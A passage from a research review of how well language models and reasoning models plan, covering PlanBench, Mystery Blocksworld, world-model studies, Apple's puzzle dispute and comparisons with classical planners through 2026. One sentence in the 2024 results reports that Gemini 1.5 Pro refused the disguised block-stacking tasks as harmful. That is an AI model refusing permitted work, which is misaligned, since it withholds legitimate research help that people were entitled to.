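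Each prompt describes the possible actions and their rules, often adds one solved example, and then gives a starting state and a goal. A program translates the model's answer into PDDL, and a plan checker called VAL executes it one action at a time. The plan fails if an action's preconditions don't hold when VAL reaches it, or if any goal fact is false at the end. A valid plan of any length counts. One task started with the yellow block on the orange one and the red block on the blue one, and the goal was to put orange on red. GPT-4 first put both yellow and red on the table, and VAL accepted its six-action plan even though four actions would have been enough.

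A model might produce such a plan from what it has read about stacking blocks, without using the rules in the prompt. PlanBench therefore includes Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the structure of every task but replaces the meaningful words with misleading ones. The planning researcher Drew McDermott had introduced this kind of disguise into the international planning competition in 1998, to check that the planners really could handle any domain. Here is one task in both versions, with red, blue, orange and yellow renamed a, b, c and d:

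| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Start | blue is on orange | b craves c |
| | red, orange and yellow are on the table | planet a, planet c, planet d |
| | red, blue and yellow are clear | province a, province b, province d |
| | the hand is empty | harmony |
| Goal | orange is on blue | c craves b |
| Step 1 | unstack blue from orange | feast b from c |
| Step 2 | put down blue | succumb b |
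| Step 3 | pick up orange | attack c |
| Step 4 | stack orange on blue | overcome c from b |

The Mystery prompt defines every action in the same vocabulary. For example, to feast b from c, b must crave c, and "province b" and "harmony" must be true. Afterwards those three facts are false, while "pain b" (the hand holds b) and "province c" are true. A reader can use these definitions to check the four steps without knowing that they are about blocks. A second disguise uses random strings of letters and digits.

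### The results in 2024

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reports results for the leading models of the time. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 600.

| | Blocksworld, no solved example | Blocksworld, one solved example | Mystery Blocksworld, better of the two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 376 | 284 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 289 | 8 |
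| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 346 | 19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 138 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 170 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 206 | 26 |

The best score on the plain version was 62.6 per cent, and no model reached 5 per cent on the disguised Mystery version. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused the Mystery tasks as harmful. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a key that translated every Mystery term back into block-stacking terms, such as "harmony" for an empty hand, but its score rose only to 10 per cent.

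The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 tasks in both versions, in an average of 0.265 seconds each on a personal computer. Changing the names doesn't affect it, because its heuristics use only the structure of the rules. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave 50 people one task each from the plain version, and 39 found a valid plan.

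These scores are now out of date. OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, solved 97.8 per cent of the plain tasks in the same month. But the earlier scores led to an influential argument about what language models can and cannot do.

### Kambhampati's retrieval argument

Subbarao Kambhampati leads the group that made PlanBench. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, answers the question in his title with no. With some details from his group's other papers, the argument runs as follows:

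1. Planning often takes search, and harder tasks need more of it.
2. A language model that answers directly builds its answer word by word from patterns in its training text. The time it takes depends on the length of the answer and is the same for easy and hard tasks.
3. Renaming the actions and objects leaves the search problem exactly as it was, so a system that really searched would do equally well. A system that relies on remembered text would do much worse.
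4. When his group renamed them, GPT-4's performance collapsed.

He concludes that the models perform "universal approximate retrieval". By this he means that they reconstruct text that resembles what they have seen but may not match it exactly, and that the result is sometimes a correct plan.

Other findings by his group fit this picture. GPT-4 was not reliably better at tasks with short plans, although short plans are the easiest for a search to find. It also solved only 106 of the plain tasks when the prompt gave the rules in PDDL, half as many as when it gave them in English, although PDDL is more exact.

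Kambhampati grants that language models know a great deal about the world, but he distinguishes knowing what actions exist and what they do from assembling them into a plan that works when carried out. A model can write a sensible-looking wedding plan with only the first ability, because people don't follow the plan literally and they sort out conflicts as they arise. If he is right, language models are a clear example of systems with broad predictive knowledge and hardly any ability to plan.

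### Replies to the argument

The first premise is true of planning in general but hardly applies to these 600 tasks. Gupta and Nau's unstack-everything method solves them without any search, and PlanBench accepts the resulting plans. GPT-4's six-action plan for the orange block is the one this method produces. A model that failed on four blocks therefore failed to follow a simple routine, which is a more basic failure than being unable to search. GPT-4's scores also suggest that search wasn't the main difficulty. With one solved example in the prompt, it found a valid plan in 206 tasks and an optimal one in 198, so requiring an optimal plan barely made the test harder. With so few blocks, though, many valid plans are also optimal.

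Defenders of the models can accept the second premise but conclude from it that the tests measured planning without writing out intermediate steps. A model that must start with the first action commits to it before writing anything about the later ones, and cannot take it back. It can only look ahead inside the network, and the chess and rhyming experiments found such look-ahead over a few moves or a single line.

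In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 space to work through its plans. They prompted it to write down the state before each action, why the action was legal, and the state after it. This raised its score from 206 to 214 on the plain tasks and from 26 to 54 on the Mystery tasks. The small gain counts against the idea that the model lacked only space. But they prompted it only to follow one plan from start to finish, not to compare alternatives or go back after a mistake. The success of o1-preview suggests that models also needed training in how to use the space.

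Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* that models plan better when the prompt contains many solved examples or when developers train them further on shortest plans. Kambhampati argues that such training only turns planning into retrieval. His group had trained GPT-3 on 1,000 solved Blocksworld tasks and called the effect limited, because it then solved only 122 of 600 test tasks. But GPT-3 had solved only 6 without that training, and none of the test tasks were among those it trained on. The searchless chess network described earlier also learned from solved examples and played well in positions it had never seen. If "retrieval" includes solving new tasks by a learned method, calling it retrieval is not a criticism, and the important question is how well the method works on longer or unfamiliar tasks.

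The renaming test in the third premise can show that a model depends on familiar words, but such a model might still do some planning. People also reason better about familiar things, and the group didn't report how people do on Mystery Blocksworld. Misleading words could also interfere with the answer, since "attack" and "feast" have strong associations. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 solved even fewer tasks with random strings (12).

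The translation key is the strongest evidence against this reply. GPT-4 could solve a third of the plain tasks, and language models are good at translating between notations. A model that translated each Mystery task into blocks, solved it and translated the answer back should have scored close to a third, but GPT-4 scored 10 per cent. It evidently could not combine abilities it had separately. This fits Kambhampati's account, but also the view that a model answering directly cannot perform that many operations in a row.

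### Losing track of the state or choosing badly

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) describes classical planning tasks as ones in which the planner already has all the relevant facts and only needs to deliberate. That is true of Fast Downward, which can call a routine that applies the rules without error. A language model has the rules only as text and has to work out what each action changes. If its plan tries to pick up a covered block, the model may have lost track of what was on top, which is a failure of prediction. Or it may have tracked every block correctly and still chosen a poor sequence of actions. VAL rejects the plan in either case, so the scores alone cannot show which went wrong.

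Results on PlanBench's other questions suggest that poor prediction was a large part of GPT-4's trouble with planning. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a legal sequence of actions and asked for the resulting state, it was right in 191 of 600 cases, slightly fewer than the 206 tasks for which it produced a correct plan. Predicting the state requires no search, but it is stricter than planning in one way, because the answer must get every fact right, while a plan can succeed even if the model is mistaken about a block that doesn't affect it.

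In 2023 the group also checked GPT-4's plans against more forgiving rules. About 39 per cent of the plans failed even under the most lenient version, in which every action was always legal and no action made anything false. Under those rules a plan can fail only if it leaves out an action needed to make some goal fact true, such as stacking the orange block on the blue one. Losing track of which moves are legal cannot explain such an omission, though the model may have wrongly treated that part of the goal as already achieved.

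*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) tested the component skills of planning separately in 13 domains. *ActionReasoningBench* (2024) similarly separates reasoning about the effects of actions from planning. In ACPBench, the models saw two worked examples and could write a short chain of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions they answered correctly. Random guessing would score 25%.

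| Question | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Which action is legal now? | 89.2 | 86.9 |
| What is true after this action? | 90.0 | 93.9 |
| Which fact could ever become true? | 76.9 | 80.8 |
| Which action could ever become legal? | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| Is this sequence a valid plan, and if not, why not? | 53.9 | 62.9 |

Both models were good at single steps and much worse at validating a whole plan. Validation requires no search, because the model only has to apply the rules to a plan it is given. Accumulating errors could account for much of the drop. If a model made independent errors in 10 per cent of steps, only 35 per cent of its ten-step runs would be free of mistakes. Planning therefore needs much higher accuracy on next-state questions than 90 per cent, even though that score seems to indicate a good world model.

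Accurate single steps are not enough either. Kokel and colleagues trained a small model, Granite 8B, on questions of these kinds from eight domains, including Blocksworld. Its average score on multiple-choice questions from those domains rose from about 20 to over 90 per cent. On PlanBench, its Blocksworld result rose from 24 to 44 (apparently out of 600 tasks), and its result in Logistics, a package-delivery domain, rose from 14 to 15. Only a little of what it learned about actions carried over to writing plans.

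Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later found, in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, that the two kinds of skill also develop differently. They gave 1,040 questions from a harder version of ACPBench to three families of open-weight models, with and without written reasoning. They then inferred the models' hidden abilities from the pattern of right and wrong answers, using a statistical method from educational testing. Two abilities explained the pattern best, and strength in one could not make up for weakness in the other. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the ability to judge which actions are legal and what their immediate effects are, but barely changed the ability to judge what is reachable and what every plan must pass through.

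The second ability resembles search because it requires surveying many possible futures. Models could often recognise a correct answer of this kind without being able to find one. They were right 63 per cent of the time when asked whether a given action could ever become legal, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but less than 3 per cent of the time when they had to produce the answer themselves.

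Huang and colleagues then did parts of the work for one model, Qwen3.5-27B. On questions about which facts are reachable, it scored 56.9 per cent with ordinary written reasoning and 70.0 per cent when the prompt included a verified list of everything reachable. When it had to write a program to produce the list, it scored only 35.4 per cent.

This last result is more favourable than it looks to the idea that planning is easy once a good world model exists. The computer running the program does all the searching, and most failures came from errors in the language model's code, often because it had encoded the rules incorrectly. Whenever the program listed the possibilities correctly, the model's final answer was right for every type of question, so the main remaining obstacle was stating the rules accurately. The study includes no model larger than 27 billion parameters and none of the leading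 closed models, so the flat trend may not hold for those models.

### Taxi routes and the map of Manhattan

PlanBench gives the model the rules. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that had to learn the rules from examples. They trained the transformers on sequences of turns from taxi rides in Manhattan, each beginning with the origin and destination. The transformers predicted a legal next turn nearly 100 per cent of the time and usually found the shortest route between two intersections. By the usual tests, they had learned both a map and how to plan routes on it.

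Vafa and colleagues show why testing whether a model's next move is legal proves little. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, the only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would still make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

Vafa and colleagues proposed two stricter tests. If two routes end at the same intersection, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they end at different intersections, it should recognise the continuations that are legal after only one of them. The taxi networks did poorly on these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the networks' routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. Performance also broke down when they forced the taxi to take detours. They concluded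 that the networks had no coherent map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree, at least about the most accurate of the networks, which was trained on random walks through the city. They found that its internal activity had a distinct pattern for almost every intersection and encoded which intersections each street connects. When they changed the pattern to move the taxi's apparent position next to its destination, the network took the turn that would have been right from there.

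They argue that the network has a good map but sometimes loses track of its current position. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's memory, so when the signal for the current position weakens, the signal for another intersection can dominate, and the network makes a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This happens mostly late in a ride that is still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of all situations in ordinary rides but 5.4 per cent in the rides used to reconstruct the map. Detours make them more common, and the network made an illegal turn in about a quarter of the rides with forced detours. Strengthening the position signal removed much of the problem.

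The dispute shows how hard it is to infer from a failed plan why it failed, since a model can make an impossible turn either because its map is wrong or because it has lost track of its position. MuZero's model had a similar weakness in situations that were rare in its training data.

Beckmann and colleagues also found a separate mechanism for choosing where to go, which they call a goal compass. It encodes the direction of the destination and favours legal turns that lead towards it. When they removed it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi had great trouble reaching distant destinations. Nobody built or trained the compass separately. The model developed it while learning to predict the next turn, because each training ride stated its destination and the direction helped with the prediction. The compass works like a heuristic and does not compare whole routes.

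## Reasoning models on planning tasks, 2024 to 2026

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write out a long chain of working before they answer. This lets the models try a plan, detect that it fails and start again, which a language model that answers directly cannot do. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. By 2026 the best reasoning models rivalled the best classical planners on difficult tasks, though they used far more computation.

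### Training a predictor to search

A model can keep everything a search needs in the text it writes. On the four-block task, it might write that it will stack B on C, then write that C is still on A and switch to unstacking C first. The text now records the state, the option tried and why it failed, and the network can use all of this to generate each later word. A model trained only to continue ordinary text rarely writes such passages, because most authors leave out their false starts.

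Reinforcement learning makes habits such as checking the state after every action common. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, have it write many attempts at each, and adjust the network to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Suppose a model checks the state after every action in 10 per cent of its attempts, and that 60 per cent of these succeed, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Attempts with checking then make up a quarter of all successes (0.06 out of 0.24). If the model learns to imitate its successes, a quarter of its next attempts will include checking, and three more rounds will raise the share to 50, 75 and 90 per cent. Developers don't have to program the habit, but it must appear occasionally before training can reinforce it.

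This is the same calculation as asking a predictor what a successful agent would do, repeated until the network behaves that way by default.

OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked. Valmeekam and colleagues speculated that it resembled AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with pieces of reasoning in place of moves. Under this hypothesis, o1 learned during training which pieces tend to lead to correct answers, and it might also have tried several continuations before choosing one when answering a question.

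A reasoning model used as a planner takes little extra code, because the same network predicts what each action does and decides what to try next. But it takes a lot of computation, both in training, which requires a great many attempts at problems whose answers can be checked, and in every later decision, because the network runs once for each token (a word or part of a word) of its reasoning.

*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to PlanBench, shows what the training involves. Twenty annotators with planning experience helped sort real problems, such as staff rotas and travel routes, into more than 30 types. One language model then wrote new problems, each with a checklist of conditions that a valid plan must meet. A second model tried to solve them, and a third checked the result. Whenever the solver succeeded, the next problem had harder constraints. Models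 trained on this material also improved on two travel-planning tests outside the training data, so developers can spread the expense of training over many kinds of task. Training was more stable on problems with a clearly defined best answer, which gave a clearer reward.

Written reasoning may also reduce how accurate the model has to be, because it lets the model catch its own mistakes. If each step is 99 per cent accurate, a second check that catches nine in ten errors would raise the share of flawless fifty-step rollouts from about 60 to 95 per cent.

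### o1-preview on PlanBench

Valmeekam and colleagues first tested o1-preview within a week of its release. In a longer study, Valmeekam and colleagues added the Logistics domain.

| Test | Number of tasks | Solved by o1-preview (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 600 | 97.8 | 40 |
| Mystery Blocksworld (misleading words) | 600 | 52.8 | 83 |
| Blocksworld with random names | 600 | 37.3 | 111 |
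| Logistics | 200 | 94 | 84 |
| Logistics with random names | 200 | 52 | 167 |
| Blocksworld with 6 to 20 blocks | 110 | 23.6 | – |

No earlier model had solved even 5 per cent of the Mystery tasks. Kambhampati had also argued that a language model spends no more time on hard tasks than on easy ones. This did not hold for o1-preview, which wrote more reasoning for Mystery tasks that needed longer plans, until the amount levelled off, possibly at a limit OpenAI had set.

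But o1-preview did much worse when the names changed, while a search that used only the rules would have done equally well under any names. The random names may not account for all of the drop to 37.3 per cent, because that version also gave the rules in PDDL instead of English, a change that had halved GPT-4's score on the plain tasks.

o1-preview solved 26 of the 110 larger tasks, each of which needed at least 20 actions. Most of the tasks it solved needed fewer than 28 actions. Gupta and Nau's unstack-everything method would have solved all 110 without search, so the model either didn't use that method or couldn't carry it out reliably for so many steps.

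Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 tasks impossible by adding one more fact to the goal. o1-preview recognised 27 as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. In Blocksworld, the hand can turn any arrangement into any other, so an impossible goal must contradict itself, for example by placing A directly on both B and C. A model can spot the contradiction by reading the goal carefully, without any search. With random names, o1-preview recognised 16 per cent of the impossible tasks and wrongly declared 11.5 per cent of the solvable ones impossible.

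At the prices of the time, running 100 tasks cost $42.12 with o1-preview, $0.65 with GPT-4o, and almost nothing with Fast Downward. Valmeekam and colleagues spent almost $1,900 in less than a week.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles, increasing the size of each step by step and checking every move with a simulator.

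In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles were Blocksworld and a game of swapping red and blue checkers along a line.

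Shojaee and colleagues compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answered directly. On the smallest puzzles, the direct versions did as well or better and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, even though they were well below their output limit.

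In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put a complete solution algorithm in the prompt, so the models no longer had to plan and only had to carry out the steps. Their accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without the algorithm. Part of the difficulty of larger puzzles must therefore have come from executing the steps and keeping track of the disks, which is closer to prediction than to planning.

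Long solutions require very accurate tracking. If errors are independent, a model must get each move right 99.73 per cent of the time to have an even chance of completing the 255 moves of the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi without an error. For the 1,023 moves of the ten-disk version, it needs 99.93 per cent.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Lawsen credited mostly to Anthropic's Claude Opus, objected to how Apple had run the tests. Lawsen estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write. At that rate, the 4,095 moves for 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens, but 13 disks need about 82,000, which is over the models' limit of 64,000. In a replication, one model stopped early and wrote that it was doing so to keep the answer from getting too long. Apple also marked the models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs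 and a three-person boat, which have no solution.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were correct, and each took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The result shows that the models knew the method, but it is weak evidence that they could have worked it out on their own, because the Tower of Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise.

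Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of the criticism and dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs from their revised paper. But they point out that output limits cannot explain a collapse at eight disks. By Lawsen's estimate, the eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. The models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255. DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed when Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from its word choice.

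An independent replication supported each side on a different puzzle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short. The model still had difficulty at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without progress. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that token limits were not the main cause of failure on this puzzle.

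On solvable versions of River Crossing, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people. That takes about 200 crossings, but a simple routine works, in which one pair stays with the boat and ferries the others over one pair at a time. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a boat that held three people, and few sequences of moves solve them.

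Hanoi and River Crossing seem to expose different weaknesses. The ferry routine is long but easy to track, because only the number of pairs that have crossed changes. Hanoi also has a simple routine, but the positions of all the disks keep changing, so one mistake spoils the rest of the solution. The tight versions of River Crossing have short solutions that the model has to search for, and only failures of this kind show that planning was hard for the model.

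### Reasoning models against classical planners

PlanBench and Apple's puzzles mostly compare language models with one another. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares these models with the strongest classical planners on much harder tasks, and its 2026 version includes newer models.

The test used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 45 new tasks generated for each so that no model could have seen the answers. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and some plans run to more than 1,000 actions. Each language model received the rules and the task in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no access to tools, so it could not write and run a search program. The validator VAL checked every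 plan, and any valid plan counted.

The planners were LAMA and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. The disguised version of the tasks replaced all the names with random strings. The table shows the number of tasks solved, out of 45 in each domain, by the best planner overall and two of the language models.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
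|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (make sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (paint a floor in a pattern) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (explore a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collect spanners and tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
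| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

LAMA solved 204 tasks and DecStar 227. Among the other language models, Gemini 3 Pro solved 233, Gemini 2.5 Pro 161 and DeepSeek-R1 157. GPT-3.5 solved none. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, solved 20 tasks and none of the disguised tasks. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 mainly to training on problems that require reasoning. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from that training.

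Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, which is a small lead given that it attempted each task only once. Scorpion Maidu, LAMA and DecStar together solved at least 253 tasks, because LAMA did better than Scorpion Maidu in Rovers (34) and DecStar did better in Childsnack (31) and Spanner (38). Even so, a general-purpose language model with no search code did about as well as programs built on decades of planning research.

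### Where each kind of planner fails

The planners were furthest ahead in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban, which also have some of the longest plans. LAMA's longest plans had 1,438 actions in Miconic, 1,194 in Rovers and 860 in Sokoban, compared with 252 in Childsnack and 62 in Floortile. Gemini 3.1 Pro could write at most 65,536 tokens of reasoning, or only about 45 tokens per action for a plan of 1,438 actions.

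Plan length probably doesn't fully explain the failures, since GPT-5 produced one valid Miconic plan of 1,729 actions. Miconic is easy in principle because the lift can always carry passengers one at a time, so failures there are more likely to come from losing track of a long routine than from a lack of search. Sokoban often requires search because a player cannot pull a box back out of a corner.

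Blocksworld plans are as long as those in Rovers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks, while the planners solved at most 29. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often used Gupta and Nau's unstack-everything method, which the planners don't have built in. A short program that followed this method would have solved all 45 tasks almost immediately, so Gemini's score is good for a general planner but poor for a solver that uses the method.

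There was a similar difference on Spanner, where LAMA solved 15 of the 45 tasks and GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all of them. Each spanner works only once, and the worker cannot go back for one he has passed. A person reading the rules soon sees that the worker should pick up every spanner on the way. LAMA relies on FF's simplified world, in which spanners never wear out, so one seems to be enough for all the nuts.

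In these two domains, the language models search less because they identify a property of the rules that makes the task simple. Researchers used to identify such properties by hand for each domain, which was a large part of the work of building a good planner. A reasoning model can sometimes identify them while reading the task.

### Recognising a disguised domain

Replacing names with random ones lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by only 14 tasks, or 6 per cent, whereas GPT-5 lost 26 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 41 per cent. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often worked out which domain had been renamed, so its small loss may not refute the claim that language models only retrieve familiar text. A grid on which an agent pushes things towards targets, for example, is recognisable as Sokoban whatever the names are.

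Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport despite the disguise, and never identified the other four domains. It could therefore have used methods from its training data in the first group, but had to rely more on the rules in the second. The disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven overall in each group, although in Transport it solved four more with the disguise than without. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been far larger in the second group.

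Recognising that an unfamiliar problem has the structure of a familiar one is a legitimate and valuable method, which human experts also use. But it limits what the test can show, because a planner that depends on recognising old problems may do badly on a new kind of problem. The four domains Gemini failed to recognise are better evidence of how it would handle new kinds of problems, although versions of them were also public before its training.

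Gemini wrote far more reasoning on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit, which made it more expensive to run even where its score barely changed. Meaningful names seem to reduce the reasoning the model needs by indicating what to try first, much as a policy prior does in a tree search.

### What a plan costs to run

The planners ran on a single processor core and usually finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer tasks than any of them, although it has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, about 125 times the memory each planner had. Corrêa and colleagues did not give the planners more time or memory to match the language models. With more, the planners might have solved some of the remaining tasks.

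Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners also keep a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan, which their comparison did not require. A reasoning model can produce a short plan but cannot reliably rule out a shorter one.

The difference in computation matters less when no PDDL file exists. A classical planner needs one, and writing it takes an expert, whereas a reasoning model can work from an ordinary description. For a task that comes up once, the reasoning model may take less work overall. A delivery company that plans thousands of similar routes every day would do better to have an expert write the file.

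### Planning with tools the model has to find

Models released in 2026 solve almost all of the original PlanBench tasks without a planner, but that test gives them all the rules in advance. In *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the model first has to find out which actions exist. The test has 327 questions about an online shop and provides 1,665 software tools, each of which turns one kind of information into another. For example, a tool might take a product name and a shop and return whether the item is in stock.

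The model cannot see the full list of tools, but it can search for ones that accept the information it already has, produce the information it needs, or do both. Every question takes at least five tool calls, and the model has up to 100 turns.

| Model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0 |
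| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 |

Planning would be easy with the complete list of tools. Liu and colleagues used ordinary code to find all the valid sequences of calls for each question, which ensured that every question had an answer. The language models struggled because they had to plan while they were still discovering the tools. The test may understate what reasoning models can do, because Liu and colleagues limited output to 8,192 tokens, an eighth of what Gemini 3.1 Pro could use in Corrêa's study.

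In 72 per cent of its failed attempts, GPT-5.4 made some progress, then called a tool that led nowhere and never made progress again. Before 78 per cent of such useless calls in failed attempts by the models Liu and colleagues analysed, the model had already found at least one tool that would have helped. Models tended to use the tools they had found most recently, even when an older one was better. This is a failure to choose well among known options, which makes it a planning failure in the strict sense.

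The stronger models also searched backwards from the goal more often. Llama 3.1 8B, which answered no question correctly, made more than 16 forward searches for each backward one. A model that searches forward from what it has now can find many tools that work, but few that bring it closer to the answer.

Liu and colleagues then replaced some of the necessary tools with broken or misleading ones, always leaving at least one route to the answer. GPT-5.4's score fell to around 30 per cent when only one route was left, and to 11.4 per cent when that route was the longest of the original ones. Tools that silently returned wrong information lowered scores more than tools that reported an error. When a model stopped with a wrong answer, telling it to keep exploring, up to five times, usually raised its score by less than five percentage points, so more computation helped little if the model had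 not detected that its plan was failing.

### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the model has to work out the rules as well. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, built 135 small turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal. A player has to experiment to learn what each control does, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. People can solve all of the games.

In May 2026 the leading models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Most of the causes it describes are faults in the world model. The models often saw which action had produced a change but didn't infer a general rule from it, or they mistook the game for one they knew from training. They also sometimes completed a level without learning why they had succeeded,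 so they couldn't apply what had worked to the next one.

Part of the problem lay in how the test passed information to the model. A model that loses its reasoning after each move has to rebuild its world model before it can plan the next one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a change that let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning from one turn to the next and compress it when it grew too long. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level under the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the change.

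Scores then rose within months. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes. With an adapter that preserves its full reasoning, it scored 99.9 per cent. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels.

Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent with the adapter, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Faisal also reports that Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, using an open-source system that can run offline.

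Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score to its harness. The harness accounts for the 37-point difference between the two scores, but it contains neither the rules of the games nor a search procedure, and only preserves what the model itself has worked out.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning its moves. In one game, it recorded the current level, the orientation of a hub, the lengths of several mechanisms and the exact controls for each operation. These notes resemble a PDDL file written by the model during play. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, has argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models of this kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026),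 he welcomed the result but said it is unknown how robust the ability is outside such tests.

These results fit the view that planning is easy once the world model is good. Models failed when they had the rules wrong, and a model that could state the rules precisely also planned efficiently. But GPT-6 Astra may have improved at both planning and modelling. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving an older model, such as GPT-5.5, the correct rules of each game and seeing whether it wins.

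More reasoning at each move also made GPT-6 Astra cheaper to run. With the standard set-up, the full test cost $48,090 at medium effort and $26,098 at maximum effort, while the score rose from 38.6 to 62.7 per cent. At maximum effort the model thought for longer but needed fewer moves, and each move requires further calls to the model. Spending more computation on planning can therefore lower the total cost when each action is expensive.

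Smaller systems have come close. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The system tests each guess about the rules with a short series of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files for later use. It had no training on the test games and no learned policy for exploring them.

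## Adding a planner or a simulator to a language model

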